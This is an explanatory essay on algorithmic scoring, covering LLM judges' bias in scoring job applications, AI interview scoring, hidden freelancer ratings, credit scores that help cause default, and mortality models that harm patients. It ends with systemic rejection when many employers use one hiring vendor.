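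Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raise a further doubt about the evidence for self-preference. A model that gets a maths problem wrong and then prefers its own answer to the correct one may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to tell which answer is right. To separate the two, they checked how often the same model preferred another model's wrong answer. When they repeated four earlier studies with this control, uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference on average. Some self-preference remained, and none of the tests involved job applications, where there is no correct answer to be uncertain about.

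### When every applicant uses AI

The most recent test compares models with each other and leaves out human-written applications. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10, producing 414,000 evaluations.

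When the judges saw only the letter, the choice of writer mattered quite a lot. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average, and letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.53 below. When the judges also saw the CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points. The judges' preference for their own letters ranged from 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash to practically nothing for Claude Haiku 4.5. These effects are much smaller than one might expect from the earlier résumé study, probably because a real application contains much more than a few sentences of summary.

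Differences between the AI tools applicants use can decide who gets an interview. In the worst combination, the 25 strongest candidates all used Llama-3.1-8B and the 25 weaker ones all used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the strong candidates lost their place in the top half, in addition to about two already displaced by random variation in scoring. Real applicants would use a mixture of tools, so the usual loss should be smaller. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues worry most about people who can't pay for a commercial model, though free versions of commercial chatbots should protect many of them.

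Letters scored highest when their content was close to the job advertisement, and letters that were easy to read also scored higher. All nine AI judges marked down letters with an emotionally neutral tone. An applicant who removes the feeling from a letter because an AI will read it could therefore lower the score, at least with judges like these.

### The same CV, ten times

Closeness to the job advertisement may also explain why ChatGPT's CVs outscored human-written ones when Privacy International tested Manatal and Talenteria. Two staff members served as candidates, one for a legal job and the other for a technical one. The prompt they used to produce the ChatGPT versions of their CVs, given in Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), included the entire job listing, so ChatGPT could borrow the listing's wording.

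ChatGPT's version of the technical CV did better even though it had a bracketed placeholder in place of the candidate's degree. On Talenteria, the best score for a ChatGPT CV was 3.67 points out of ten above the worst score for a human-written one, but the typical gap was smaller.

Scores depended heavily on luck. The same human-written CV, sent to ten identical listings for the legal job, scored between 5.5 and 7.23 on Talenteria. On Manatal, a single ChatGPT CV for the technical job received both 55% and 78%. In Talenteria's AI video interviews, the legal candidate's scripted answers scored between 4.9 and 6.0 in different sessions. When the testers set the platform to reject anyone below 6, two of the ten identical legal candidates scored below the cutoff. The software didn't apply the rule consistently and left both of them unsorted.

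Privacy International used free trials and only two people's CVs, so the tests can't show how often this happens to real applicants. Talenteria (2026) replied that its product is meant to support recruiters, not replace them. The company has since moved to a newer model and now lets recruiters override a score. The tests do show how hard it would be for an applicant to learn from experience. Someone who rewrote a CV and saw the score rise from 5.5 to 7.2 would credit the new version, but on Talenteria, scoring the old one again could have produced the same rise.

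### Years under a hidden score

Freelancers on online platforms get repeated chances to learn what raises their score, since it follows them from job to job. For *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Rahman spent more than three years studying a platform that had introduced an opaque rating algorithm to separate freelancers' scores more clearly, interviewing freelancers, collecting records and joining the platform as a registered user. The freelancers knew the score affected their access to work but couldn't identify its criteria. Rahman calls their situation an invisible cage, a form of control in which people can't predict what leads to success or when the rules will change.

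Freelancers on a platform that scored them with a hidden formula reacted in two main ways. Some kept experimenting to raise their scores, and others limited what they did on the platform. Their choice depended on how successful they already were, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their score had recently fallen. The hidden formula seems to have made their behaviour more varied, whereas law schools, which could read the U.S. News formula, became more alike.

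*Algorithms and their Affordances* (Bellesia, Mattarelli and Bertolotti, 2022) identifies the platform in Rahman's study as Upwork and mentions that some workers there cut their rates or worked for free to protect their ratings. This is an unusual kind of gaming because clients get a better deal. But it makes the score a worse guide to skill, since a freelancer can earn a high rating by charging less.

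Bellesia and colleagues interviewed 66 skilled freelancers on GigStars, a pseudonym for a large platform. The platform combines clients' public star ratings with private ones that freelancers never see, and shows the result as a percentage once a freelancer has completed six reviewed jobs. It reveals some of the rules, such as that having several long contracts open at once lowers the score, but freelancers can't tell by how much.

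Newcomers mostly saw the score as a barrier and did what they thought the algorithm required. Once established, some valued the score for making them visible to clients, some came to see it as an extension of themselves, and others treated it as a rule of the game. Some of them found the experience bearable or even exciting.

The two accounts differ mainly in how they explain people's reactions. Rahman explains them by a freelancer's circumstances, such as dependence on the platform, while Bellesia and colleagues explain them by what each person thinks the score can do for them. Both could matter, since a freelancer with other income is freer to see the score as an opportunity. Interviews can't show how common each reaction is, and they may miss people who left a platform early because of a bad score.

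### What happens to a whole applicant pool

Laboratory experiments start with people who have already agreed to take part, but real applicants can decide not to apply. If the best ones don't, the employer ends up with a weaker pool however well it scores the rest. *Human-AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) found that fewer people applied when a language model helped to evaluate them, even alongside a person. The drop was larger among women. Women who disliked competition applied least often, although they received the best evaluations of any group when an AI judged alone.

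The best field evidence concerns interviews. For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised three real technology jobs in the United States in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned applicants to record answers to interview questions with no interviewer present, to attend a live online interview, or to have no interview. About 85% continued when there was no interview, compared with 68% for the live interview and 40% for the recorded one. Recorded interviews also deterred many of the best-qualified applicants, and deterred women slightly more than men.

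AI assessed some of the recorded interviews and people assessed others, so this large effect can't be attributed to an AI judge. In a separate experiment with hypothetical job adverts, people saw recorded interviews as less fair and assumed that they had more rivals. A conversation with an AI may not put people off in the same way. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel with 70,884 applications, in which some applicants spoke to an AI interviewer and others to a human one. It reports that the AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. Human recruiters still judged every applicant, so this result provides little evidence about AI scoring.

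Avery and colleagues compared AI and human scores for 1,019 completed interviews. The AI's scores were at least twice as good as the human scores at predicting how applicants' careers stood a year later. Part of that advantage could be circular, because most of the 100 largest American companies use the same tool and some may have scored the same people with it. If the advantage is real, an employer that switched to recorded interviews and AI scoring could rank its applicants more accurately but have a weaker pool to choose from.

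Laboratory studies also can't show what happens when everyone adapts at once. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, half of the applicants used the judge's model. If all ten had used it, each would have been back to four chances in ten, and the employer would have learned less about them from their summaries. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues cite evidence of this from Freelancer.com, where Galdin and Silbert found that widespread AI writing made applications much less informative and that high-ability workers got hired 19% less often. They also cite work by Wiles and Horton, who gave both employers and job seekers access to generative AI. Applications increased, but workers and jobs were not matched more efficiently.

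## Scores that help cause what they predict

Most of the responses described so far come from people trying to score well. A score can also affect people who make no such effort, by changing the terms lenders offer them, what they believe about their own prospects, or how others, such as doctors, treat them.

It is hard to prove that a low credit score helps cause default, because people with low scores would be expected to default more often even if the scores did no harm. Comparing borrowers with scores of 600 and 700 doesn't help much, since they also differ in income, debts and habits. Researchers need people whose scores differ for reasons unrelated to their finances. A few have found such reasons in the detailed rules of credit scoring and bank regulation.

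### Five points from a counting rule

When someone applies for a loan, the lender checks their credit report, and the check is recorded as a "hard" inquiry. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) lists these inquiries as an input to American credit scores, but a much smaller one than payment history and outstanding debt, which together account for more than 65% of the variation in scores. Someone with several inquiries may be desperate for money or only comparing offers, so one scoring rule counts multiple inquiries within 14 days as one.

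Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, used this rule to find people whose records were equivalent but whose scores differed. Suppose Ana applies to two lenders 13 days apart and Ben applies to two lenders 15 days apart. Both credit reports show two inquiries, but the score counts one for Ana and two for Ben. A two-day difference should have little to do with ability to repay, so if people like Ben default more often, the lower score is the likely cause. Economists call this comparison of people just above and below a cut-off a regression discontinuity design.

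An extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. It didn't affect default among people with clean records, but it raised the default rate by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people with earlier derogatory marks, such as a past default. Credit scores also predict default over two years, defined as falling at least 90 days behind within eight quarters (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024, *Credit Scores*). Anyone checking the scores' accuracy would therefore count the extra defaults as correct predictions.

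For people with earlier marks, Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling. In a hypothetical case where people with scores of 550 default 20 percentage points more often than people with scores of 600, the scores would cause at least 2.6 of those points. The rest could reflect real differences in risk.

The comparison would mislead if careful borrowers knew the rule and hurried to finish their applications within 14 days, because the people just past the cut-off would then be less careful. But some of that difference should also have appeared among people with clean records.

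A more serious doubt concerns the exact size of the effect, which is less convincing than its direction. If every five-point drop in score raised the default rate by 3.2 percentage points, a 50-point drop would raise it by 32, which is hard to believe. The effect may instead be concentrated in a few people. Where lenders use cut-offs, most people lose nothing from a five-point drop, while a few lose a loan or pay much more for it. Yet even if one person in five crossed a cut-off, the default rate among those people would have to rise by 16 percentage points to produce the average increase.

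Worse credit terms seem a likelier cause than discouragement, since few people would notice a five-point drop in their score. Even a small bill can get a borrower who is already short of money into trouble, as Burke and colleagues found with credit-builder loans.

### A downgrade caused by the exchange rate

Peru offers a clearer case of bad luck. Banks there rate each borrower from 0 (normal) to 4 (loss). If a bank that holds at least 20% of a person's debt gives them a bad rating, their other banks must adopt it. Garmaise and Natividad (*Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints*, 2017) studied how this rule worked from 2001 to 2011, when many Peruvians borrowed in both soles and US dollars.

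A borrower may be badly behind on a dollar loan that makes up 19% of their debt, but up to date on a loan in soles. If the dollar strengthens a little, the bad loan passes 20% of the debt, and the bank that lent the soles must downgrade the borrower even though they are paying it on time. If the bad loan had been the one in soles, the same change in the exchange rate would not have caused a downgrade.

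Garmaise and Natividad compared borrowers just above and just below the 20% line. The difference in their ratings was statistically clear for about five months, but the effect on lending came later and lasted longer. Among people who stayed with a bank, total loan balances were unaffected after a year, but were more than 30% lower after two years and more than 35% lower after three. The banks had enough information to work out that the exchange rate was to blame, but apparently didn't use it.

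Garmaise and Natividad conclude that the bad rating reduced lending by staying in the borrower's credit history. Regulation is another possible explanation, since Peruvian banks must set aside money against each loan, from 1% of its value for a normal rating to 100% for the worst, which makes a downgraded customer cost more to keep. But that extra cost had faded before lending fell.

Borrowers above the line tried to recover. Among people who already had a loan in judicial collection, a status that follows severe delinquency, those above the line were 12 percentage points more likely to pay off at least one such loan within a year. By the third year, though, borrowers above the line were 3.7 points more likely to have left the consumer loan market (the average was 15%) and 2.7 points more likely to have had a loan in judicial collection (the average was 13%).

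That last figure is uncertain because it is significant only at the 10% level and looks too large for the share of people it could have affected. The researchers placed people above or below the line using the previous month's debts, but people also borrow and repay during the month. So in the same kind of model, being above the line raised the chance that the bad loan really exceeded 20% by only about 13 points. If the whole effect fell on that 13%, their rate of judicial collection must have risen by about 21 points. Other methods put the increase in that chance at up to 35 points, and at 35 points the collection rate of the people affected would have risen by about 8 points. The fall in lending is statistically firmer, but the same arithmetic suggests that it is overstated too.

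### Lower scores without more defaults

In Britain, scores fell much further with no sign of worse repayment. Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2016), in *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation*, followed 51,355 first-time applicants to a chain of shops that made small loans, typically £200 for six months, at an average interest rate above 700% a year. The lender assigned applicants to loan officers more or less at random, apart from matching some by language. Some officers approved more people than others, so comparing applicants who got a lenient officer with the rest isolates the loan's effect.

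Taking a loan lowered the borrower's credit score by 4.7% in the same quarter and by about 10% after a year, or roughly 50 points for someone with the average score of 539. Missed payments can't explain the immediate drop, because debt collectors, if anything, looked up these borrowers less often that quarter. The scoring model seems to have lowered scores because of the loan itself.

The 2016 draft concluded that the lower scores then led to more default, but its estimates were very imprecise. It put the increase in the share of borrowers with any default after a year at 37 percentage points, give or take 56. The later version, *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness* (Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania, 2020), finds that the loans reduced scores and bank credit but did not affect later repayment. It describes a "self-reinforcing stigma of high risk". Someone who takes a high-cost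 loan gets a lower score, loses access to banks and has to return to high-cost lenders, whose loans keep the score low even though the borrower has become no worse at repaying.

Other British evidence suggests the opposite. Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2019), in *How do payday loans affect borrowers?*, matched credit files to 99% of the payday loans approved in the UK over two years and found that the loans caused persistent increases in default. But a payday loan affects a borrower's budget as well as their score, so the cost of repaying it could explain the defaults even if the score had no effect.

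### Why the estimates differ

The largest estimate comes from Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Alexander Wirth of the University of Michigan, whose work appears in Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate*. They studied an online lending marketplace after a regulatory change in March 2020 gave borrowers of similar risk different scores. A score one standard deviation higher cut default over the following year by 76%.

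| Study | What changed | Effect on default |
|---|---|---|
| Duarte and Fonseca, United States | Score five points lower | Up 3.2 points over two years for people with earlier marks, no change for others |
| Garmaise and Natividad, Peru | Risky loan pushed above the 20% line | Up 2.7 points by the third year |
| Liberman and colleagues, Britain | High-cost loan, with a score about 10% lower after a year | None |
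| Purnanandam and Wirth, United States | Score one standard deviation higher | Down 76% over one year |

Part of the disagreement is about units. A standard deviation of credit scores is usually tens of points. Assuming 10% of borrowers would otherwise have defaulted, a 76% cut is 7.6 percentage points, which is a smaller reduction per point of credit score than Duarte and Fonseca found. The date matters too, since access to cheap credit may have been unusually valuable at the start of the pandemic.

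The effect also depends on how far a person's score can still fall. The British lender normally required a score of at least 400, and for applicants near that minimum, taking a loan didn't lower the score at all because they were already in the worst group. This is compatible with Duarte and Fonseca's finding of harm only among people with bad marks, since those people vary a lot and an extra inquiry could still lower their scores. The people most at risk are probably those with scores low enough to make a lender hesitate, but not so low that every lender has already refused them. Garmaise and Natividad point out that American mortgage lenders use fixed cut-offs, so noise or a minor reporting difference can decide which side of a cut-off a borrower is on.

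A low score can make default more likely by raising the interest rate, which makes a loan harder to repay. It can also make default less likely by getting the applicant refused, since they then have no loan from that lender to default on, although the refusal may leave them without money for another bill. The British borrowers lost bank credit, which could explain why their repayment didn't suffer. In Peru too, people mainly lost access to loans, and trouble took about three years to appear.

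A mark on a credit report can do harm only if lenders pay attention to it. In April 2023, the three main American credit bureaus stopped reporting medical debts below $500. *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports* found no direct benefit for people with debts just under that limit. Those debts had barely helped predict default, so lenders had little reason to respond to their removal.

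Public records other than bankruptcies mattered more. The credit bureaus removed them from reports in 2017, and according to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, people who lost such a record saw their credit card limits and card debt both rise by 6%. Among people who had never had a record, lenders also shifted credit away from parts of the market where records had been common. Removing a record can therefore help the people who had it while reducing credit for similar people who never did.

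### What people believe about their scores

The Peruvian borrowers who paid off their worst loans acted contrary to the prediction. Garmaise and Natividad suggest the downgrade was a wake-up call. The emails in Homonoff and colleagues' experiment with student borrowers seem to have worked similarly, but in Peru the downgrade also made credit harder to get.

Beliefs can also make a bad prediction come true. Ladeira studies discouraged borrowers, who don't apply for credit because they expect a refusal. Between 13% and 18% of American households were discouraged in 2019, a share comparable to the 11% to 23% that lenders rejected. Some of them would presumably have got a loan. By not applying, they also miss the chance to build a credit history, and a later lender may refuse them because their history is too short.

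In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) showed people fundamentally erroneous algorithmic scores of themselves, and people's behaviour moved towards the scores. Bauer and Gill attribute this partly to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen, and partly to "moral wiggle room", meaning that a low score gives people an excuse to behave selfishly. Some of the effect appeared only when the score came from an algorithm rather than a human expert.

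Whether a bad score improves or worsens behaviour may depend on who gains from proving it wrong. A borrower who starts paying on time avoids late fees and gets cheaper credit later. Someone who treats others better than a low score predicted may get nothing for it. If so, showing people their scores is safer when they have a clear interest in raising them. Disclosure can help people correct a mistaken score, but Bauer and Gill's results suggest that it can also lead them to behave as the score predicted.

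### How the usual test rewards extra defaults

A lender that checks its score in the usual way may see the extra defaults it causes as an improvement in the score. Suppose 100 borrowers have high scores and 100 have low ones. If they all got the same loan terms, 5 of the high-scored borrowers and 15 of the low-scored ones would default. But the lender charges the low-scored group more, and 20 of them default.

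| | Equal terms | Worse terms for low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults among 100 high-scored borrowers | 5 | 5 |
| Defaults among 100 low-scored borrowers | 15 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mean squared error of calibrated forecasts | 0.0875 | 0.104 |

On equal terms, there are 20 defaulters and 180 other borrowers, which makes 3,600 pairs of one defaulter and one other borrower. The defaulter has the lower score in 1,425 pairs, and the scores are tied in 1,750. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (1,425 + 875)/3,600, or 0.64. On the worse terms, there are 4,375 pairs. The defaulter has the lower score in 1,900 of them and 2,075 are tied, so the AUC rises to 0.67. The score now separates defaulters from other borrowers better because it helped cause five more defaults in the group where it predicted them.

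Squared error moves the other way. If the lender predicts each group's default rate correctly, a group with default rate *p* has an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). For the low-scored group, this rises from 0.1275 to 0.16 because defaults become more common and therefore harder to forecast.

Duarte and Fonseca reach the same conclusion about companies that make scores. A company that aims for accurate forecasts would want to limit self-fulfilling defaults, but one that aims to separate defaulters from non-defaulters would not, because the defaults its score causes count in the score's favor. Separation is a common way to compare credit models. *Predicting Consumer Default*, for example, judges a credit score against its own model partly by the Gini coefficient, which equals 2 × AUC − 1. In the lender's case, the Gini coefficient would rise from 0.28 to 0.34.

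The result for separation doesn't depend on these particular numbers. With two groups of equal size and default rates *h* (high-scored) and *l* (low-scored),

AUC = 1/2 + (*l* − *h*)/[2(*l* + *h*)(2 − *l* − *h*)].

As long as *l* is above *h*, every extra default in the low-scored group raises the AUC. Squared error gives less dependable protection because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is one half. Once more than half of a group has the bad outcome, making the outcome more common also makes it easier to forecast. Few lenders serve customers that risky, but doctors often have patients who are more likely to die than survive.

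### When doctors act on a prediction

Some hospitals use models that predict whether a patient will die, partly to judge whether further treatment is futile. Fybish and Susnjak write that a high predicted risk can lead a clinical team to withdraw life-saving treatment and give supportive care, and that the withdrawal can then cause the predicted death. The patient may be unconscious throughout, so the effect needn't depend on what the patient believes or does.

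In an invented example, a hospital has 100 severely ill patients and 100 moderately ill ones. With full treatment, 60 of the severe group and 30 of the moderate group die, and a model trained on past records predicts exactly these rates. The hospital decides that full treatment is futile for anyone with a predicted risk above 50% and withholds it, so 80 of the severe group die. Twenty more people die because of the model, yet its AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75. Even its squared error improves, from 0.225 to 0.205 with the original predictions, or to 0.185 if the hospital retrains the model.

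*When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out mathematically when a model can harm patients by helping to cause the outcomes it predicts. It identifies a class of models that harm a group of patients when used, yet still rank patients by risk at least as well as before. A hospital that checked only this ranking after introducing such a model would keep using it.

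A calibration check would reveal the problem in this example, because the model predicted 60 deaths in the severe group and 80 occurred. But the hospital has to check before it retrains the model. A retrained model would correctly predict 80 deaths. Its predictions would then be stable, and the records would not show that treatment would have saved some of the patients who died.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated before a hospital starts using it and the same predictions remain well calibrated afterwards, then using the model hasn't changed outcomes, so it was useless for deciding on treatment. A model that improves care ought to become miscalibrated, since fewer patients should die than it predicted. Loss of calibration alone is therefore no reason to abandon a model. The hospital needs to know whether more or fewer patients are dying than predicted,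 and whether the model's use is the reason.

### Predictions that prevent what they predict

A self-defeating prediction leads people to act in a way that stops it from coming true. For example, when a model flags patients as likely to be readmitted to hospital, they may get follow-up care that keeps them from returning.

Suppose 30 of 100 flagged patients and 10 of 100 unflagged patients would return without follow-up. With follow-up, only 12 of the flagged patients return. The model has helped prevent 18 readmissions, but it now looks barely better than chance at predicting who will return. The next table compares this case with the two harmful ones, again assuming that forecasts match each group's actual rate.

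| Case | Bad outcomes in the high-risk group | AUC | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender charges low-scored borrowers more | 15 → 20 of 100 | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.0875 → 0.104 |
| Hospital withdraws treatment | 60 → 80 of 100 | 0.65 → 0.75 | 0.225 → 0.185 |
| Hospital adds follow-up care | 30 → 12 of 100 | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.150 → 0.098 |

Choosing among these models by the change in their AUC would mean keeping the two that did harm and dropping the one that helped. Choosing by squared error would be right for the lender and the follow-up care but wrong for the withdrawn treatment.

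Follow-up care also gives patients a reason to want a bad score. Fybish and Susnjak note that patients who know the "high-risk" label brings extra attention might exaggerate their symptoms or understate their support at home to get that attention. This would waste some of the hospital's effort and make the model appear to have prevented readmissions that were never likely.

Fybish and Susnjak describe two views on whether modellers should use these effects or remove them. One treats a prediction's influence as potentially good, while the other tries to anticipate people's responses and counteract them. They relay the philosopher Donal Khosrowi's objection to both. Choosing predictions for their effects can make them less credible, because values then shape what is supposed to be a forecast, while counteracting every effect may lose real benefits. The conflict seems manageable for readmissions.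 The hospital can forecast each patient's risk if they receive no follow-up and use that to decide who needs it, as long as nobody later mistakes the forecast for a prediction of what will happen with follow-up.

Credit scores can also undermine their own predictions, sometimes harming the borrower. In *Winners and Losers of Marketplace Lending*, Chava, Paradkar and Zhang compared people who borrowed through a large online platform with neighbours who had similar credit records and had failed to get the bank credit they wanted. The platform's borrowers at first cut their credit card balances by 42%, and their credit scores rose by 21 points. Their card limits then went up. Within a year their card balances had returned to their original level, on top of the new loan, and over the next two years they became more likely to default. In another version of the study, Chava and Paradkar report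 that card defaults rose most among subprime borrowers, who already had weak credit.

Here a higher score, which is supposed to indicate a safer borrower, helped make the borrower riskier. Purnanandam and Wirth found the opposite on the lending marketplace they studied, where higher scores sharply reduced default. Both results can be true if a higher score helps people when it makes a given debt cheaper but hurts some of them when it brings offers of more debt.

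## What happens when many institutions use the same score

A low credit score can affect more than a person's ability to borrow, because American insurers, landlords and employers also look at credit records. Similarly, when many employers buy their screening from the same vendor, one judgement about an applicant can affect that person's chances with more than one of them.

### Credit scores outside lending

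Doctors use a drug "off-label" when they prescribe it for a purpose the regulator has not approved. *The Off-Label Use of Consumer Credit Ratings* (Rona-Tas, 2017) applies the term to any use of a credit score except helping a lender judge whether a borrower will pay.

At that time, more than 90% of American car insurers used credit history in some way, apparently because it predicted claims better than a driver's accident record did. Insurers suggested that people who pay their bills also drive carefully. Rona-Tas thinks money is a likelier explanation. A driver with savings can pay for a small repair without reporting it, to avoid a higher premium, but a poorer driver has to file a claim. If so, insurers charge poorer drivers more even when they don't have more accidents than richer drivers. Rona-Tas doesn't test this explanation directly either.

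Renting is closer to the score's original purpose, since rent is also a monthly bill. The case for using credit records in hiring is much weaker. In a 2009 survey of 433 firms, 60% checked the credit of at least some candidates, and 13% did so for every job. Yet Rona-Tas found little or no evidence that credit records predict how well people work.

Sharing a record also spreads its mistakes. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, 13% of consumers found errors whose correction changed their credit score, and 5% moved into a better risk class. Suppose a serious error affects 5% of records, and a lender, an insurer, a landlord and an employer each make a wrong decision whenever they rely on a faulty one. If all four use the same record, 5% of the people they assess will receive four wrong decisions.

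| | Each keeps its own records | All four use one record |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed by at least one wrong decision | 18.5% | 5% |
| People harmed by all four | 0.0006% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions per person, on average | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Sharing a record doesn't change the number of wrong decisions, but it makes them all fall on the same people. A large lender has little reason to care, because errors for and against borrowers roughly cancel out across its loans, though they don't for an individual borrower.

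Off-label use can also strengthen the feedback between a score and the behaviour it predicts. In the earlier example of a lender that kept retraining, the true default rate was 0.09 + 0.25*θ*, where *θ* was the predicted rate, and the true rate settled at 12%. Suppose insurers and landlords also start charging more to people with a high predicted risk. Those people then have less money for their debts, which raises the 0.25 to 0.4, and the default rate settles at 0.09/(1 − 0.4), or 15%. The lender's model is still perfectly calibrated, but the lender is losing money on defaults that other companies' prices helped to cause.

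Feedback gets stronger if the results of using a score outside its intended purpose go straight into the next score. In 2007 the credit bureau Equifax bought TALX, a company with payroll records on a large share of American workers. Equifax later sold lenders Decision 360, a product that combined credit history with data on income and wealth. If an employer turns someone down because of a bad credit record, the lost income can then count against that person a second time.

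Rona-Tas admits that the loop often breaks. An employer can overlook a bad record, and relatives can help with the rent. Some of the links have evidence behind them, such as the studies of how low scores cause default, but Rona-Tas has no data that follow people around the whole loop. The figures on off-label use are at least nine years old, so current practice may differ.

### Classification situations and eigencapital

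Two people who have never met may both pay more for insurance and put down a larger deposit on a flat because their credit records are similar. Fourcade and Healy (2017), in *Seeing like a market*, call this shared position a classification situation. Companies sort people into categories based on their data, and a person's category affects which products they can buy and at what price. Unlike members of a social class or an ethnic group, people in the same classification situation may not know they have anything in common.

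Fourcade and Healy use a second term, eigencapital (or übercapital), for the advantage people get from their digital records. A good credit history is eigencapital because its owner can use it with a bank, a landlord and perhaps an employer. The two ideas need separate names because someone with little eigencapital can still be valuable to a company. For example, companies may pay a lot for a list of people with gambling problems.

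Their book *The Ordinal Society* (2024) takes the argument further and describes a society organised around scores and rankings. Other sociologists have raised several objections. Chorev (2025), in *Symposium on The Ordinal Society*, doubts that institutions are moving towards a single ranking of people, since a credit card company and a university want to know different things. In the same symposium, Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra asks whether the theory describes countries such as Mexico and Brazil, where smartphones are common but people pay less attention to managing their scores. Greta Krippner objects that insurers still set prices largely by groups such as age, gender and marital status. Insurers have been slow to base prices on each customer's own behaviour, partly because behavioural scores are hard to combine with the old categories.

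In their reply, Fourcade and Healy say they never predicted one score for everything. They compare a credit score to a diploma, which is only one part of a person's cultural capital. They also argue that scores and categories work together, since a cut-off on a scale creates a category. For example, children who score above a cut-off on an IQ test count as gifted.

The reply makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. If eigencapital can consist of many different scores, it matters how closely they agree. Someone with a poor credit score and an excellent freelancer rating is in a very different position from someone who scores badly everywhere. Krippner's point about insurance is compatible with Rona-Tas's 90% figure, because an insurer can use credit history to place a customer in a broad price band and still rely on age and gender within it. But Krippner's point does show that a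 score can spread through an industry without replacing older ways of judging people.

### Why institutions adopt the same score

Institutional isomorphism is the tendency of organisations in one field to become alike. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three routes to it, which they called coercive, mimetic and normative.

In the coercive route, the law or a more powerful organisation pressures institutions to use the same score. According to Rona-Tas, American lenders were at first reluctant to let computers decide who got a loan. But the rules implementing a 1974 law against credit discrimination protected lenders from lawsuits if they used statistically sound scores. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, adopted the FICO score in their own underwriting. After that, mortgage lenders could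 hardly avoid using it.

Organisations take the mimetic route when they copy others because they are unsure what works. A personnel manager who can't tell which hiring tool finds the best workers can still defend buying the one that most rivals use. More than 60% of the hundred largest American companies used the hiring vendor HireVue in May 2023, according to a report cited by Bommasani and colleagues. This figure doesn't prove that the companies copied each other, since each may simply have liked the product.

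Scoring also spreads by a normative route, through professional training and standards. Fourcade and Healy describe professionals advising organisations to gather as much data about individuals as possible, even when nobody yet knows what to do with it. People who learned this as good practice can take it from one employer to the next, and an organisation that holds a lot of personal data has an obvious reason to start scoring people.

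Institutions that use the same score can still make different decisions. Two lenders can buy the same credit score and set their cut-offs at 620 and 700. Conversely, institutions that use models from different vendors can reject the same people if the vendors trained those models on similar data, so the number of vendors is a poor measure of how alike decisions are.

The best evidence that a shared score makes institutions more alike still comes from law schools, where both interviews and admissions data show schools responding to the same formula. The evidence about individuals is mixed. People describe themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI to judge them, but the freelancers Rahman studied reacted to a hidden score in different ways. A shared score probably does more to make people alike when they know, or think they know, what it rewards.

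### Rejected by every model

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The best evidence on its effects in hiring comes from pymetrics, the vendor with the online games. Its records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Each applicant had a single ID, which let Bommasani and colleagues compare the same person's results at different employers.

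They looked for systemic rejection, which occurs when every institution a person applies to rejects them. They counted an applicant as rejected if the vendor's model didn't recommend them. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

The 4% figure is quite uncertain because only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions. It represents about 21 people, and the margin of error puts it between roughly 2% and 6%. The figure for four applications is much more certain because it covers 35,712 people. The 84% of applicants who applied only once provide no evidence about systemic rejection.

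Some rejections were bound to match because pymetrics used some of its models at more than one company. Few people applied to two companies that shared a model, however, so most of the systemic rejection came from different models rejecting the same people. Those models used the same stored game results, so one bad session could hurt an applicant's chances at several companies, much as an error in a credit file can hurt a borrower's chances with both a bank and a landlord.

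### How much rejection to expect by chance

Some people would be rejected everywhere even if every model decided independently. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If every applicant had that same chance of rejection from each model, and the decisions were independent, the chance of ten rejections would be 0.418 to the tenth power. That is 0.016%, or about one person in 6,100, and the observed 4% is about 250 times as high.

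This estimate is wrong because some positions reject far more people than others, and applicants don't choose positions at random. Suppose half of all applicants apply only to positions that reject 70% of people, and the other half only to positions that reject 13.6%. The average rejection rate is still 41.8%. But the first group's chance of ten rejections in ten applications is 0.7 to the tenth power, or 2.8%, and the second group's is practically zero. Overall, 1.4% of applicants are therefore rejected all ten times, nearly 90 times the simple estimate, even though every decision is independent.

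Bommasani and colleagues avoid this mistake by using the rejection rates of the positions to which each person actually applied. For someone who applied to *k* positions,

chance of systemic rejection = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ,

where each *r* is the share of applicants that one position rejected. The baseline is the average of this product over everyone who applied to *k* positions. It amounts to replacing each person's ten applications with applications from ten strangers, one to each of the same positions, and asking how often all ten would fail. The observed rate of systemic rejection was higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

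Bommasani and colleagues also tested the baseline on an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large American companies. The baseline closely matched the results there, since 58.2% of the fictitious applicants with two applications heard back from neither company, compared with a baseline of 57.7%. The team suggests that the extra systemic rejection in the pymetrics data may be specific to having one vendor assess everyone.

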